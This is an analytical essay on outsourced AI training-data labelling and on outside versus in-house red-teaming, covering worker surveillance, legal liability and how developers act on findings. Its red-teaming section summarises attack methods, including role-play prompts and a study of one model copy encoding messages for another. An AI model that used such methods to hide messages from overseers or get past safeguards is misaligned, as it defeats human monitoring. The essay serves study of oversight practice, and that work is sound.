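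Mistakes are harder to correct after a vendor closes, because some of the records the developer needs may belong to the vendor. OpenAI has the finished labels, but unless it also recorded who made each one, it can't trace a bad label to its source, and it will soon have nobody at Sama to ask. Sama's files on output and counselling sessions, if it kept them, could also help settle the disputes between Sama and its workers.

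Nobody has said publicly what will happen to those files. In *Navigating Customer Data Sales*, a legal guide for companies in financial distress, Mushahwar, Posner and colleagues (2025) point out that data is often among the most valuable assets such a company has left. Mishandling it can lead regulators to intervene, and protecting it takes money the company is short of. Their advice is general, but the danger is obvious for a firm whose clients sent it intimate footage. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring copies of the records with each delivery and proof that the vendor has deleted the rest. Records of in-house labelling stay with the developer by default.

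Staff knowledge is harder to copy. The people who had learned how to apply OpenAI's categories to awkward cases dispersed in 2022, long before the liquidation. Written rulings would have survived, but they would have covered only the questions that someone had answered. Meta's moderation work seems to have passed to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. Foxglove, a group campaigning for the moderators, told TIME that workers there reported even lower pay and no proper mental health support. Majorel did not respond.

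A company may remain liable for outsourced work after its contract with the vendor ends. Former Facebook moderators have sued both Sama and Meta for $1.6 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not registered in Kenya. A labour court rejected that argument in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The rulings allow the moderators to sue Meta but do not decide whether it owes them anything. In December 2023, a judge separately found Meta not in contempt of court for failing to pay moderators whom Sama had laid off, DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported.

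If Sama's money runs out, Meta may be the only defendant able to pay. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*, Ngugi (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, complains that outsourcing leaves injured workers pursuing a contractor. Liquidation means workers can recover less from the contractor, which makes the client's legal position more important. A bill could still change the law. According to a separate page of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 Kenyan technology workers have challenged the bill, which they say would protect companies like Meta and Sama from such claims.

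These suits concern Facebook moderation. According to the AI Incident Database, former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's Parliament for stronger protections. If a Kenyan court accepts a claim against one foreign client, it might accept a claim against another.

### Whether the chain hid the problems

Researchers who study outsourced AI work tend to blame failures like these on the structure of the supply chain. Another explanation is that OpenAI managed its vendor badly and a more attentive client would have avoided them.

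Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, report several weeks of fieldwork at two image annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that managers passed clients' categories down to annotators, who mostly took them for granted. Annotators who take a category for granted won't report that it fits badly, though to the client their acceptance looks like successful direction. At Sama, at least one labeller noticed a poor fit and asked OpenAI about it.

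In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, and observed work at three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They concluded that the instructions reflected the clients' view of the world and that workers obeyed them partly because they were poor and depended on the income. Sama's workers also depended on their income, and some objected when the traumatic work ended, but the team that objected to the illegal images did not simply obey. Neither study compared outsourced workers with a developer's own labellers, who also get their categories from their superiors.

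Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought that people earlier or later in the chain should deal with the harms described in ethics guidelines. The study concerned software that developers assemble from other people's components, so it applies to labelling only by analogy. Still, OpenAI's reply that Sama was responsible for mental health resembles the engineers' answers.

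*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), a conceptual paper with no interviews or sample, argues more generally that when companies build on one another's services, each can see only part of the chain. It calls the limit of a company's view the accountability horizon. This explains little about OpenAI and Sama, because Sama was OpenAI's direct contractor. OpenAI could have visited the office, spoken to labellers and compared hours with output.

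OpenAI also knew how to manage contractors closely, as it had done for the Reddit summaries in 2020. The $200,000 contract may have got less attention because close management takes up researchers' time. The missing rule about C4 images and the unanswered question both look like ordinary management failures that could have happened with an in-house team.

Closer monitoring would not necessarily have been enough. One of Sama's labellers told Tech Policy Press that Meta's tracking system ran alongside Sama's and recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Yet the public learned from journalists what Meta's labellers were watching, and Sama's workers made similar complaints about both Meta and OpenAI. Meta may have known about the problems and tolerated them.

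The two explanations also overlap, since distance from the workers can be part of what a client is buying. SOMO, a research group that studies corporate power, reports in *Kenya* that the first of the Kenyan suits made this argument about Meta. A company that expects blame for whatever it knows has a reason not to ask, although nothing in TIME's reporting shows that OpenAI reasoned this way. The supply-chain argument is most convincing on working conditions. OpenAI left those to Sama, and could have received accurate labels every week without learning that a labeller had asked to see a counsellor alone and been refused.

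## Monitoring and legal responsibility on Outlier and Mercor

OpenAI could have visited Sama's office and talked to the labellers, but a developer that buys labelling through Outlier or Mercor has no office to visit because the freelancers work at home on their own computers. The platforms compensate with software that tracks the workers closely. Most of what it records seems to stay with the platform, and little of it helps anyone judge whether a label is right.

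Scale AI, which supplied labellers for both of OpenAI's summary projects, launched Outlier in 2023, according to Nieman Lab. Meta, OpenAI and Google are among its clients, and Meta also owns 49 per cent of Scale. Mercor started as a recruitment site for engineers the same year, and switched to training data when AI developers began asking it for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients.

### How a task reaches a freelancer

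A New York Magazine feature, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows an unemployed content writer, given the pseudonym Katya, through one Mercor project. She answered an advertisement from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor's site and an interview with an AI. Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. It then added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other people reviewed the finished work.

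Managers called the developer "the client" and did not tell Katya what the project was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

The freelancer sees the instructions and the task. The reviewer, who may be another contractor, sees the freelancer's answer. The platform has the worker's name, identity documents and hours, and sometimes screenshots. The developer receives the finished data and whatever else its contract provides for, and these contracts are rarely public.

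Secrecy about the client is common but not universal. *Behind the Face of AI* (2026) describes two trainers in France, Clara and B, who know that they work for "a large social media company" through Outlier. Some of Mercor's contractors know that they are improving ChatGPT. However, Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes African freelancers who helped a secret American military unit through the platform Appen without realising it. AFP (2025) reported that non-disclosure agreements also stop many workers from talking about the job.

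Clients have reasons to want anonymity. Scale said in 2023 that it had set up Remotasks, an older labelling platform, separately "to protect customer confidentiality", according to Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’ Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI’s Subsidiary*. But labellers who don't know who the client is can't ask it questions. The communications expert who described her platform project to Bianet said team leaders rarely answered requests to clarify faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some had put "No DMs!" on their Slack profiles. In OpenAI's 2020 project, by contrast, the researchers held office hours.

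### Whose software, and whose records

Outlier's freelancers work on Outlier's website, whereas the 2020 labellers worked on OpenAI's, so Scale is in the best position to know who did each task and how long it took. Under Outlier's *Privacy Policy*, if a "business partner" created a worker's account, the partner's administrator may have access to the information in it and control over it. The partner could be a developer, which might then be able to monitor workers more closely, but it could equally be another staffing firm.

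Reports on Mercor describe the monitoring software in some detail but are less clear about where the tasks run. A developer might supply its own labelling tool and keep a full history of every answer, while Mercor keeps the records of hours, pay and identity. In that case, the developer could find all the work from one careless account but would need Mercor's help to identify the person using it.

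Even workers can wait a long time to get their own records from a platform. Four Outlier workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and none got an answer, according to legal complaints described in *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (Reuters, in The Straits Times). A paying client has more leverage, but only if its contract covers the records.

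### What the platforms record

Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Noyb says that Outlier uses more than 900,000 freelancers and alleges that up to 19 trackers follow them as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research collective that investigated the platform, found that the resulting file could be used to replay a whole session as a video. Noyb also says that Scale makes workers repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona, a verification company, and that this breaks European rules on biometric data.

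Some of the trackers belong to Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. Noyb says they receive workers' contact details, internet addresses and other identifiers. Volný points out in *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) that sending such data does not prove that anyone used it for advertising. The practice extends beyond Scale. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring products and found that all nine passed identifying data about workers to third parties.

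Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". According to The Straits Times article *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it disclosed its practices to workers, obtained their consent, and used standard tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. The regulators have not yet ruled. Part of the factual dispute is narrow, since Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* itself provides for selfies, video and images of identity documents at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". The open questions about these checks are whether Scale needs so many and whether people who depend on the income can freely consent to them.

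On some projects, Scale uses a separate tool that records time and screen activity. Scale says workers opt in and switch the tool on themselves. Volný found that Outlier's terms for the tool, published in August 2026, provide for about one screenshot a minute and occasional video, and warn that private messages may appear in the pictures.

Mercor also requires time-tracking software. The plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor*, a Texas lawsuit, allege that Mercor monitors screens with a program called Insightful and deducted hours before paying them, according to Infobae. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the software was meant to ensure workers weren't cutting corners. Storing such detailed records is also risky, since a 2026 hack of Mercor reportedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers,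 among other material.

### Fast work under close watch

Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier for DiPLab, says workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows an average of 7.2 minutes per task for someone who works without a break, or 4.8 minutes for someone who takes eight hours off.

Some tasks are short enough for this, such as choosing the more polite of two brief replies, which might take a minute. Checking the facts in two long answers about kidney disease would take much longer, and a worker chasing the bonus would have good reason to skip it. Le Bonniec doesn't specify which tasks earned the bonus. For any of them, a complete recording of the session would show that the worker was busy, but somebody would have to redo the task to find out whether the 180th judgment was careful.

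Someone also has to review the recordings. At one screenshot a minute, an eight-hour day produces 480 screenshots per worker, or almost half a million for a project with 1,000 people. Software can check them for other programs or long idle periods, but these are only loosely related to accuracy.

Time pressure seems widespread. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union conducted the survey with a campaign group, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers data workers in general, not specifically those on Outlier or Mercor.

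Pay can fall without the developer noticing any change in what it receives. Infobae's summary of an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada describes a designer who earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended, then saw the same work reappear days later under another name at $16. In the economists' models of labelling, workers take less care when careful work pays less.

### Workers who use chatbots

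Many workers can now finish tasks faster by using a chatbot. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a 2023 study in which Veselovsky and colleagues, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that chatbots had done between 33 and 46 per cent of the work, a range that Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* also gives. They combined a detector trained on examples of ChatGPT's summaries with logs of keystrokes and pasting, so keystroke records can be useful when analysed for a definite purpose. The estimate is old, the sample was very small, and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

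Recent reporting gives no comparable rate, but it shows that contractors still use AI to do their work despite clear bans. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said people used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to lose the job. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

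Reviewers look for repeated phrases, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. One document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, or to explain their suspicions to the worker, who might learn to hide the signs. These rules are sensible, but they leave reviewers to judge by the writing itself, and most labels are a choice or a score with no writing to examine.

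According to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a worker called "Alice" told New Scientist that only the most careless get caught using chatbots, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual habits. Another worker, "Bob", broke the rules himself, then was promoted to a job that included catching others. He checked screenshots taken at random moments and found chatbots in browser tabs and sometimes incriminating folder names on the desktop. The platform was Outlier and the screenshot tool was Hubstaff, according to passages of the article that users reposted in a forum thread started by Infrapink. Bob said managers' attitudes to chatbot use ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

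Screenshots catch habitual users better than occasional ones. Suppose the software takes one screenshot a minute and a worker has a chatbot open for 10 seconds in each task. The chance that a screenshot shows the chatbot is one in six for a single task, but about 97 per cent over 20 tasks. If the worker reads the chatbot's answer on a phone, the chance is zero.

One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, and doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. If 90 per cent of honest labellers prefer the first answer and 5 per cent of all labellers deliberately choose the wrong one, the share choosing the first answer falls only to 86 per cent. Deliberately wrong choices would matter much more where each item gets a single label, as most did in OpenAI's 2020 project.

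### Borrowed accounts and false identities

Even if a platform records every keystroke, it may not know who is typing. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as buyers, sellers and account owners in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in labelling accounts. Outlier pays workers in rich countries more, so a Kenyan worker can gain by using a Spanish or Canadian account and sharing the pay with its owner. The traders hide the worker's location with residential proxies, which route internet traffic through an ordinary home connection.

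One contact started to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish phone number, and the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Another took $100 from them for an account, demanded $50 more and never handed it over. A Kenyan worker showed them a Canadian account he said he had used the week before, in return for half of the earnings. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and the investigation does not show how much of Outlier's work is done through traded accounts. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the company was catching some of them.

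Outlier did not directly answer when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain who was doing the work. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. The trade in accounts is Scale's best argument for the repeated face checks that noyb opposes, but the checks are imperfect, since an account's real owner could presumably pass one and then hand the account back to the person using it.

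Forbes Croatia's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* reports that, according to former employees, the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Two sources said the scheme was discovered because Mercor was paying contractors more than it billed Anthropic, and that Anthropic did not know about it. Mercor said that it had recovered the money and that no client had lost any. Anthropic declined to comment.

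Five former employees also told Forbes of suspicions, dating back to November 2024, that North Koreans with stolen identities were working for Mercor, in some cases on projects for American developers such as Anthropic. One source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered excellent code. A client that inspected only the code would therefore have been satisfied. Mercor dismissed one early suspect, a trusted project manager, after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion. It has since set up an anti-fraud team and, like Scale, uses Persona.

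Reports of plainly bad work reaching Scale's clients are fewer, and the companies dispute them. In June 2025 the magazine Inc., citing internal documents, reported that freelancers on a Scale project for Google had submitted spam, including gibberish and chatbot answers. Scale said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. Two months later TechCrunch reported that some researchers at Meta considered Scale's data poor and preferred Surge and Mercor, although Meta had just bought its stake in Scale. Meta denied there was a quality problem.

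### Why close control carries a legal cost

American law gives companies a reason to avoid controlling how freelancers work. Under the traditional test, a company that controls how a person works, as well as what result they deliver, is likely to be that person's employer. California goes further and presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. Companies must pay the minimum wage, overtime and payroll taxes for employees, but not for genuine contractors.

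Two companies can also be joint employers of the same person, so a developer that manages a vendor's workers too closely could become liable for people it never hired. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers trained labellers, answered their questions and dismissed the weakest, and a lawyer could cite each of these as evidence of control. Courts weigh many facts together, and the risk evidently did not stop OpenAI, but a developer avoids it by leaving management to the platform.

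Developers can audit finished labels and trace errors at little legal risk, because a customer can inspect what it has bought and send back faulty goods without becoming anyone's employer. Telling individual workers how to do the job, or watching them do it, is riskier.

Platforms control workers without formally employing them. Dubal argues in the Yale Law Journal's online forum that treating workers as self-employed left platform companies free to experiment with controlling them remotely through software, because employment law did not protect these workers. Scale AI's *Personnel, Applicant, and Candidate Privacy Policy* (2024) covers Scale's own workforce but excludes people who complete tasks, whom it treats as contractors of a separate company, Smart Ecosystem. Outlier's terms let it close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason.

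The plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor* cite Mercor's monitoring and its control of their pay rates, hours and screens as evidence that it wrongly classed lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. Mercor has asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration, a private process in which each worker would have to proceed alone. On 12 November 2026 the court issued an order on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but its text was not public four days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Infobae lists among Mercor's clients, are not parties to the case.

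*McKinney v. Scale AI*, in the San Francisco Superior Court, concerns unpaid wages and expenses. Scale, Smart Ecosystem, the staffing company HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case. They denied breaking the law and maintained that the workers were independent contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Lawyers' fees could take up to $4.2 million, leaving about $8.3 million before other costs. Bianet includes psychological harm among the settled claims, but Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* describes a separate federal suit over psychological harm.

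Using a separate company did not keep Scale out of the case. A settlement does not decide whether the workers were employees, and arbitration in *White* would probably keep any answer private. Developers will therefore have little guidance on how closely they can manage a platform's freelancers, so the cautious choice is to manage them less.

### Labellers hired directly

Developers who hire labellers themselves do not face that choice, but they use much the same software. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hired its "AI tutors" directly to write, label and check training data. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had told tutors to install Hubstaff, the tool Bob used at Outlier, on their computers. Meta went further, and in April 2026 began recording keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents on its American employees' computers to train AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta's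 employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

xAI had two advantages over Outlier's clients. It could tell tutors exactly how to work without worrying about whether that made it their employer, and it could look at the tracking data without asking a vendor. Neither guarantees better labels. A tutor can consult a chatbot on a phone as easily as a freelancer can, and xAI has not published agreement rates like those OpenAI reported for its contractors.

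Direct hiring did not make the workforce stable either. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team, as it replaced general tutors with specialists. Like OpenAI when Sama withdrew its team from OpenAI's project, xAI lost people who had learned how to apply its guidelines, though xAI chose the timing.

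## Outside and in-house red teams

Developers can train on labels as soon as they arrive, but a red-teamer's finding has no effect until someone at the developer acts on it. Oversight of red-teaming therefore depends partly on what happens after testing ends. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) ask organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Without those steps, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

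### How OpenAI runs an outside campaign

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues, describing the company's practice up to November 2024, divide a red-teaming campaign into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing which version of the model they get, giving them an interface and instructions, and turning the results into evaluations.

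OpenAI's own staff usually decide first what to test, based on early evaluation results and the new abilities they expect, and then look for testers who suit those areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. The outside experts can narrow or widen the list. Without their additions, nobody would test for risks that OpenAI's staff had not thought of.

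Testing a model without safeguards shows early on what it might be capable of, but that version is awkward to use and differs from what the public will get, so the findings may be obsolete by release. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is already using it. Versions with some or all of the safeguards fall in between.

OpenAI has given testers access through code, which lets them run many prompts automatically; the ordinary product, which shows them what a customer would see; and a specialised feedback platform, which can display several answers side by side with set questions about each. If OpenAI owns the platform, it can presumably also see failed attempts, which testers might leave out of a written report. In exploratory campaigns, OpenAI often lets testers choose what to explore, while in structured ones it may specify the areas to test,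 the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for results.

Testers usually record findings in a set format, which typically includes either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. Ahmad and colleagues accept that this format will have to change as conversations grow longer and models start to use other software.

OpenAI staff then check whether an existing policy covers each finding and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. Testers and OpenAI sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, and OpenAI makes the final decision.

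In two cases, OpenAI acted on what outside testers found. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which could help fraudsters and was not what OpenAI intended. OpenAI used the data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the voice differs from the approved ones. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode text and decode it again, so OpenAI studied whether one copy of the model could encode a message for another to decode. OpenAI chose these examples itself and does not say how many findings it received or fixed, so they are good evidence that outsiders' findings can reach the right engineers, but not that they usually do.

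### The limits OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations. Two are the information leaks and unfair head starts mentioned earlier. They also say that findings go out of date as models change, that campaigns take more time and money than smaller organisations have, that reading harmful material can hurt the testers, and that people need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is as models improve.

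That last limitation is serious for oversight. A developer hires a virologist because its own staff can't tell whether the model's advice on virology is dangerous, so they can't easily tell whether she has judged it well, even when they can see everything she did. Paying a second virologist to rate the same answers without seeing the first one's ratings would help, but it would add to a cost that Ahmad and colleagues already find high.

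These OpenAI staff members also say that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. This is a notable admission that a developer should not be the only judge of what to do about a finding.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic had earlier tried a much larger and less selective approach. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 American crowdworkers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to misbehave. The models are obsolete, but the paper is unusually open about how Anthropic judged what the crowdworkers found.

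Each worker wrote a short plan of attack and then talked to a model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic again left "harmful" undefined, and did not tell workers which of 12 model versions they were talking to. Workers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful.

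Anthropic then had other contractors, all from Upwork, review 1,000 of the attacks, with three people rating each one. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for more than two raters. Kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker raised the second figure to 0.55. The researchers describe this as "poor to fair agreement".

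If 35 per cent of all ratings are successes, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would give the same verdict on about 77 per cent of attacks. But when one rater called an attack a success, another would call it a failure about a third of the time. A developer that paid a bonus for each success, or published a success rate, could get quite different numbers by changing the judges.

The disagreement is not necessarily a problem with contractors. The reviewers were also contractors, and the paper gives no ratings by Anthropic's employees for comparison. Whether someone made the model "say something bad" is a vague question, and employees might have disagreed about it just as often.

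Some attackers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether these attackers had the expertise to tell if the answers would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects.

How Anthropic paid red-teamers also affected what they found. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. Some reused a template that asked for an insult about one group after another, which produced many attacks but taught Anthropic little. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the data, so a few people's habits strongly influenced it.

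Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that the released data lacked, such as asking the model to play a malicious character. No crowdworker in the data attacked the models' ability to write code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. These gaps favour in-house testers, who knew more about what the models had learned. But Anthropic had kept its instructions to crowdworkers vague to encourage creativity, and could have told them about the code. It also did not count what its staff found, so nobody can say how much better they did for the same effort.

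Anthropic trained a preference model on the workers' choices between replies, as it would with ordinary labels, so an engineer did not need to read each finding. This avoids losing findings between tester and engineer, but it puts the poor findings into training along with the good ones. Larger chatbots trained with the preference model were harder to attack according to that model's scores, but this is weak evidence because the training aimed to raise those scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with chatbot size.

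The crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering time and the cost of training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold, so a developer that hires outside testers still has to do most of the work itself.

### Microsoft's in-house team

Microsoft set up its own AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team only identifies risks, and the staff responsible for each product develop the remedies. Findings therefore have to pass between groups even within one company.

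For each finding, the team records the system it tested, the kind of person it was imitating, the steps to reproduce the problem, the underlying weakness and the possible damage. The team may imitate an attacker or an ordinary user, since ordinary users can also cause failures by accident.

One team can hand a conventional security fault to another fairly easily. In one operation, the red team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which could let a specially made file reach Microsoft's internal systems. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The fault was easy to reproduce and explain, and its severity was clear.

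Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content is much harder to deal with. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a red team may not know how often it would happen again, why it happened, or whether everyone would consider the answer harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, for example, their team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In-house teams face these uncertainties too, but they can repeat tests more easily.

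An in-house team can also retest a model after a fix. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of red-teaming and fixes. Outside testers could do the same, but only if the developer paid them for more than one round and kept giving them access.

The in-house team relied on subject experts in several operations where neither its own staff nor an automatic grader could judge the model's answers. It was also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on how to test chatbots with distressed users. Microsoft doesn't say whether all of these people were its employees. Microsoft and OpenAI were each describing their own work, and neither reported how many findings led to fixes, so the two papers can't show whether engineers are more likely to act on findings from in-house or outside red teams.

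### Why findings do not lead to fixes

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eight were in-house testers or engineers who also did testing, and two worked for outsourcing firms. The others were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on a government project. More than half had less than a year's experience.

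One obstacle was resistance from managers. Companies usually called in the testers after building the product, so a serious finding threatened the release date. An outsourced tester said his team managed to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system. Managers at first liked some of the false weather warnings the team produced and thought they might make good publicity, but they ordered the attacks to stop when they understood how serious the flaw was. The team switched off the features its attacks relied on, and the defenders had no way to repair the underlying weakness. Another said that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

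In-house staff met resistance too. An engineer who tested her own company's virtual try-on app said early results fell short of the standard for Apple's app store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Outside and in-house testers face similar incentives, because an outsourcing firm that embarrasses a client may not get another contract and an employee who delays a launch may not get promoted.

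Some organisations aimed only to satisfy the regulator. An in-house tester at an online retailer said the company would settle for being the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. At a social media company, an in-house team of four divided up a list of sensitive keywords and discussed little else. The outside expert on the government project worked in much the same way from a list of four to five thousand restricted terms. These organisations directed their testers clearly, but so narrowly that the testers were unlikely to find anything new.

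One of the university researchers said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the defenders expect them. This is mainly a danger for in-house teams, but outsiders can pick up the same blind spots from a client. A manager told the outside expert not to use attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them, so the expert could not test whether those attacks still worked.

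Red-teamers also tended to have little authority. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns, whose reports a senior engineer could ignore as easily as a contractor's.

Ren and colleagues' study has signs of an in-house advantage. Both of its examples of testers who also helped with remedies were in-house. One wrote reports with suggested improvements for other departments, and the other's team worked out where and how to fix each problem. The study can't show how common this is, because it included only two outsourced testers and had no independent record of what got fixed. It does make clear that companies still face pressure to ignore red teams they employ.

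### An illustration: one finding by two routes

In an invented case, a developer is about to release a chatbot. In about one in ten long conversations with people caring for an elderly parent, the chatbot tells them to make up for a missed blood-thinning tablet by giving two the next day, which could cause dangerous bleeding. An engineer has to fix this before release.

Suppose a pharmacist on a three-week contract finds the fault. She saves the conversation, rates the risk as high, and explains why doubling this drug is worse than doubling most others. The vendor that hired her puts 300 findings, including hers, into a spreadsheet with room only for the user's last message, the chatbot's reply and the rating. A month later the engineer pastes the user's message into a newer version of the model and gets sensible advice. He tries four more times and sees nothing wrong. Even with the whole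 conversation and the right version, he would have a 59 per cent chance of missing the fault in five attempts. He can't ask the pharmacist about it, because her contract has ended and the vendor won't pass on her address, so he closes the report.

Suppose an employee finds the same fault. She knows which version she was using, runs the conversation 50 times, which leaves only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing the fault, and shows the engineer the bad answers on her screen. Because she is not a pharmacist, she can't tell that the advice could kill someone, and she rates the risk as medium. She never enters the finding in the company's tracking system because she has already told the engineer. A week later he moves to another team, and his replacement has no record of the fault.

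The developer could have kept most of what the pharmacist knew at little cost. OpenAI's format for findings would have preserved the conversation and her reasons, though Ahmad and colleagues do not mention recording the model's version or how often a fault recurs. A testing platform could save the version automatically, and the developer could pay the pharmacist for a few extra hours to answer questions. The employee's written record is just as easy to secure, but she lacks medical knowledge, and the developer would have to find a pharmacist to supply it.

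### Duties on both sides

Cybersecurity firms deal with similar problems by agreeing on each side's duties before they start. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should do the same. The two sides write rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the legal limits and the form of the results. The testers must stay within the rules, demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for how much it matters. The host must work with them on a remedy and agree who will tell other affected parties. If the host takes on that job, it must keep the testers informed, and the testers should consider following up if they hear nothing.

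In the invented case, these duties would have given the pharmacist a reason to ask what had happened to her report and required the engineer to tell her before closing it. They would also help the employee, whose company may have no written rules for its own red team because everyone assumes colleagues will talk to one another.

Sinha and colleagues offer an argument but do not test whether such rules lead to more fixes. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming. None of the papers described the planning before an exercise, whereas papers on conventional cybersecurity often did. Researchers may plan their work without writing about it, so the review is better evidence of a gap in reporting than of a gap in practice.

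Rules can't always produce a fix, because many weaknesses in AI models have no complete remedy. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each weakness as an example of a wider class and adding layers of protection around the model. If an engineer had blocked only the pharmacist's exact conversation, the chatbot could still have given the same advice about other drugs.

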